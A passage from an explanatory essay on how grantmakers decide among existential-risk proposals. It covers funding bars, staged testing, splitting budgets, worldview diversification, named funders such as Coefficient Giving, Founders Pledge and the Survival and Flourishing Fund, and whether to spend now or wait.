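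Staged testing, like shortlisting, can reject good projects. If a treaty that would work has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. A pilot of inspections has another weakness, because the governments that volunteer are probably not the ones most likely to cheat.

Some funders already make separate grants for testing and for expansion. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations that jointly fund nuclear-risk projects, offers $50,000 to $200,000 for testing or refining an approach and up to $1 million for larger projects that can demonstrate feasibility (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Second Call for Proposals*, 2026). Applicants must explain how their work would change particular people's decisions, but none of the ten application questions is about what result would make them stop.

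### A funding bar

A funder with many applications can't compare every pair. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a minimum return, or bar, that a grant usually has to meet. One unit of return is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as about 100,000 units. The bar is around 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant with a 10% chance of returning 30,000 units per dollar passes, because its average return is 3,000.

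The bar rises when the funder finds better opportunities and falls when it has more money to give. The funder can also use the bar to judge when further research is unnecessary. Coefficient Giving considered a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. It multiplied together the probabilities that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and get lead out of the market, and estimated a return of about 6,500 units per dollar. The grant would still have cleared the bar if that estimate had been three times too high.

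Coefficient Giving uses this method mostly for global health, and its bar would help little in choosing between B and C. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, with an average of 40 healthy years left, B would save a year of healthy life for about $1.60. Even Proposal A, the emergency exercise with the lowest impact, would do so for about $6. A funder of existential risk work therefore needs a stricter bar. It could use B's result, a cut in risk of one in 500,000 for each $1 million, and hold its money back when no proposal reaches that level.

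### When to spread the money

If results scale with money, splitting the $10 million equally between B and C would produce an expected cut of 0.00192 points, which is the average of the two and lower than B alone. A split makes total failure less likely but doesn't raise the expected result, so uncertainty about which proposal is better is not enough reason to split the money.

The answer changes if the first dollars do the most good. Suppose half the budget would get 70% of B's benefit, or 0.0014 points, and 65% of C's, or about 0.0012. Funding both then gives 0.0026 points, more than fully funding either one. But if each campaign needs the full $10 million to have any effect, splitting the money achieves nothing. The Consortium's first call had $5.44 million for nearly 500 applications, so an equal split would have given each about $11,000, far below the $50,000 minimum request.

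Moral disagreement is a separate reason to spread money. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing funds between four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens, which focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Work against factory farming may look far better than health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, and looks worthless if it doesn't matter at all. Because no experiment can settle this, Coefficient Giving divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

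In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) suggests that a funder trying to approximate expected value should estimate the relative value of projects in different areas, then move money until the last dollar does equal good in every area and every year. Coefficient Giving also describes equalising the good done by the last dollar across causes, but doubts that all worldviews share a scale for comparing it. The two approaches are compatible if the funder equalises returns within each worldview and uses judgement to divide money between worldviews.

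For B and C, the moral argument mostly doesn't apply. Both proposals aim to lower the same risk, and the disagreement is about how much a grant would help a treaty. More information could reduce that disagreement, so a funder should consider a test before a permanent split.

If nine foundations already support the oversight body, the tenth may do more good by funding the treaty. But if each foundation gives a little and expects others to pay the rest, a project may not get enough money to start.

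### How two funders divided their money

According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted about $1.68 million to ten projects that year. Six of them, which received 55% of the money, supported unofficial talks between experts from rival or allied countries. The largest grant was $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started. The fund also paid $140,000 for planning possible US–China talks on very advanced AI, which is close to funding the first stage of a staged project. It spread its money across ten organisations, but much of it went to work based on one idea, that reducing conflict between great powers also reduces other risks.

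Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers because many nuclear projects need more money than a single funder can provide. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which received about $450,000 on average. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, can be verified. Members don't all have to agree on a project. Founders Pledge is named as a supporter of only one, a $440,000 project on crisis communication between nuclear powers, and contributed about $40,000 to it.

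The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors on grants, relies more on calculation. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), 12 evaluators each drew a curve for every application they assessed, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far he would defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn made the final adjustments. The Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants that round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected.

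This procedure lets a few enthusiastic evaluators support a project that doesn't interest the others. MIRI, which drafted the AI treaty, received a recommendation of about $1.6 million, 97% of it from a group of three evaluators. A committee that needed a majority might have given MIRI far less. But the procedure also makes it easier for a harmful project to get funded when only a few evaluators mistake it for a good one.

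The curves look more precise than the judgements behind them. Mowshowitz (2025), one of the evaluators, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there was no time to seriously investigate every promising application and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

The curves show falling returns. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff simulated how another $5 million or $15 million would be divided. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would get $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 and then $990,000. Some of the difference may arise because staff used a different rule to divide the next $10 million.

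The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has a form of staging. A full round takes six to eight months, but trusted individuals can approve a smaller "speculation grant" that usually arrives within a month. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, these individuals' budgets later grow or shrink depending on how evaluators in the main process value the grants they made. This rewards them for predicting what later evaluators will think, which may not be the same as choosing projects that lower existential risk.

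A newer platform extends the method to many donors. Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that each funder states how much it values extra money for each organisation, and the funders take turns giving to their best remaining option. When their preferences overlap, they share the cost. A funder could understate its interest in the hope that others will pay, but Mowshowitz expects that to be obvious.

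### Waiting and acting now

Waiting gives a funder time to learn, and invested money can grow. Suppose investments return 5% a year after inflation, so that $1 becomes $1.63 after ten years. If the opportunity to influence a treaty has a 2% chance of disappearing each year, there is an 82% chance that it will still exist after ten years, and saving the dollar is worth about a third more than spending it now. If the yearly chance is 10%, saving is worth 57% as much as spending. Waiting breaks even when the yearly chance is just under 5%, not counting the value of what the funder learns.

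Founders Pledge held $7.5 million in its catastrophic-risk fund in December 2025, about two-thirds of everything donors had ever given to the fund. It planned to spend most of the money in the coming quarters, so the large balance isn't evidence that it had decided to wait for years. But it also wanted to be able to respond quickly in a crisis, which a funder can't do if it has already committed all its money.

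Other funders think time is short. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving warned in a message on the blog Astral Codex Ten (*Open Thread 428*) that the window for reducing the risk of engineered pandemics "may be short". It expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* includes a section called "The window is closing". It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and promises decisions within eight weeks.

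When a funder is told that a window of opportunity is closing, it should estimate the probability that the window will close in a given year, since the claim could mean 2% or 50%. It should also ask what event would close the window, because campaigners have a reason to describe every year as the last chance.

Future donations can make acting early more attractive. Mowshowitz expects large donations from people who sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If returns fall as spending rises, a dollar may do more good before that money arrives than after. Early work can also give later donors something to fund, such as an inspection method that already works.

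A funder can act on part of a strategy and wait on the rest. In the staged example, the legal draft and expert criticism cost $250,000, or 2.5% of the budget. The foundation could pay for both now, put most of the remaining money into B, and look for partners if the draft survives the criticism. If it feared missing a policy window, it could start looking for a government sponsor now instead of waiting for that result. This would add about $435,000 to the average cost and might save a year. The extra spending would be sensible if a summit were approaching, but not if nobody could name an event that would close the window.
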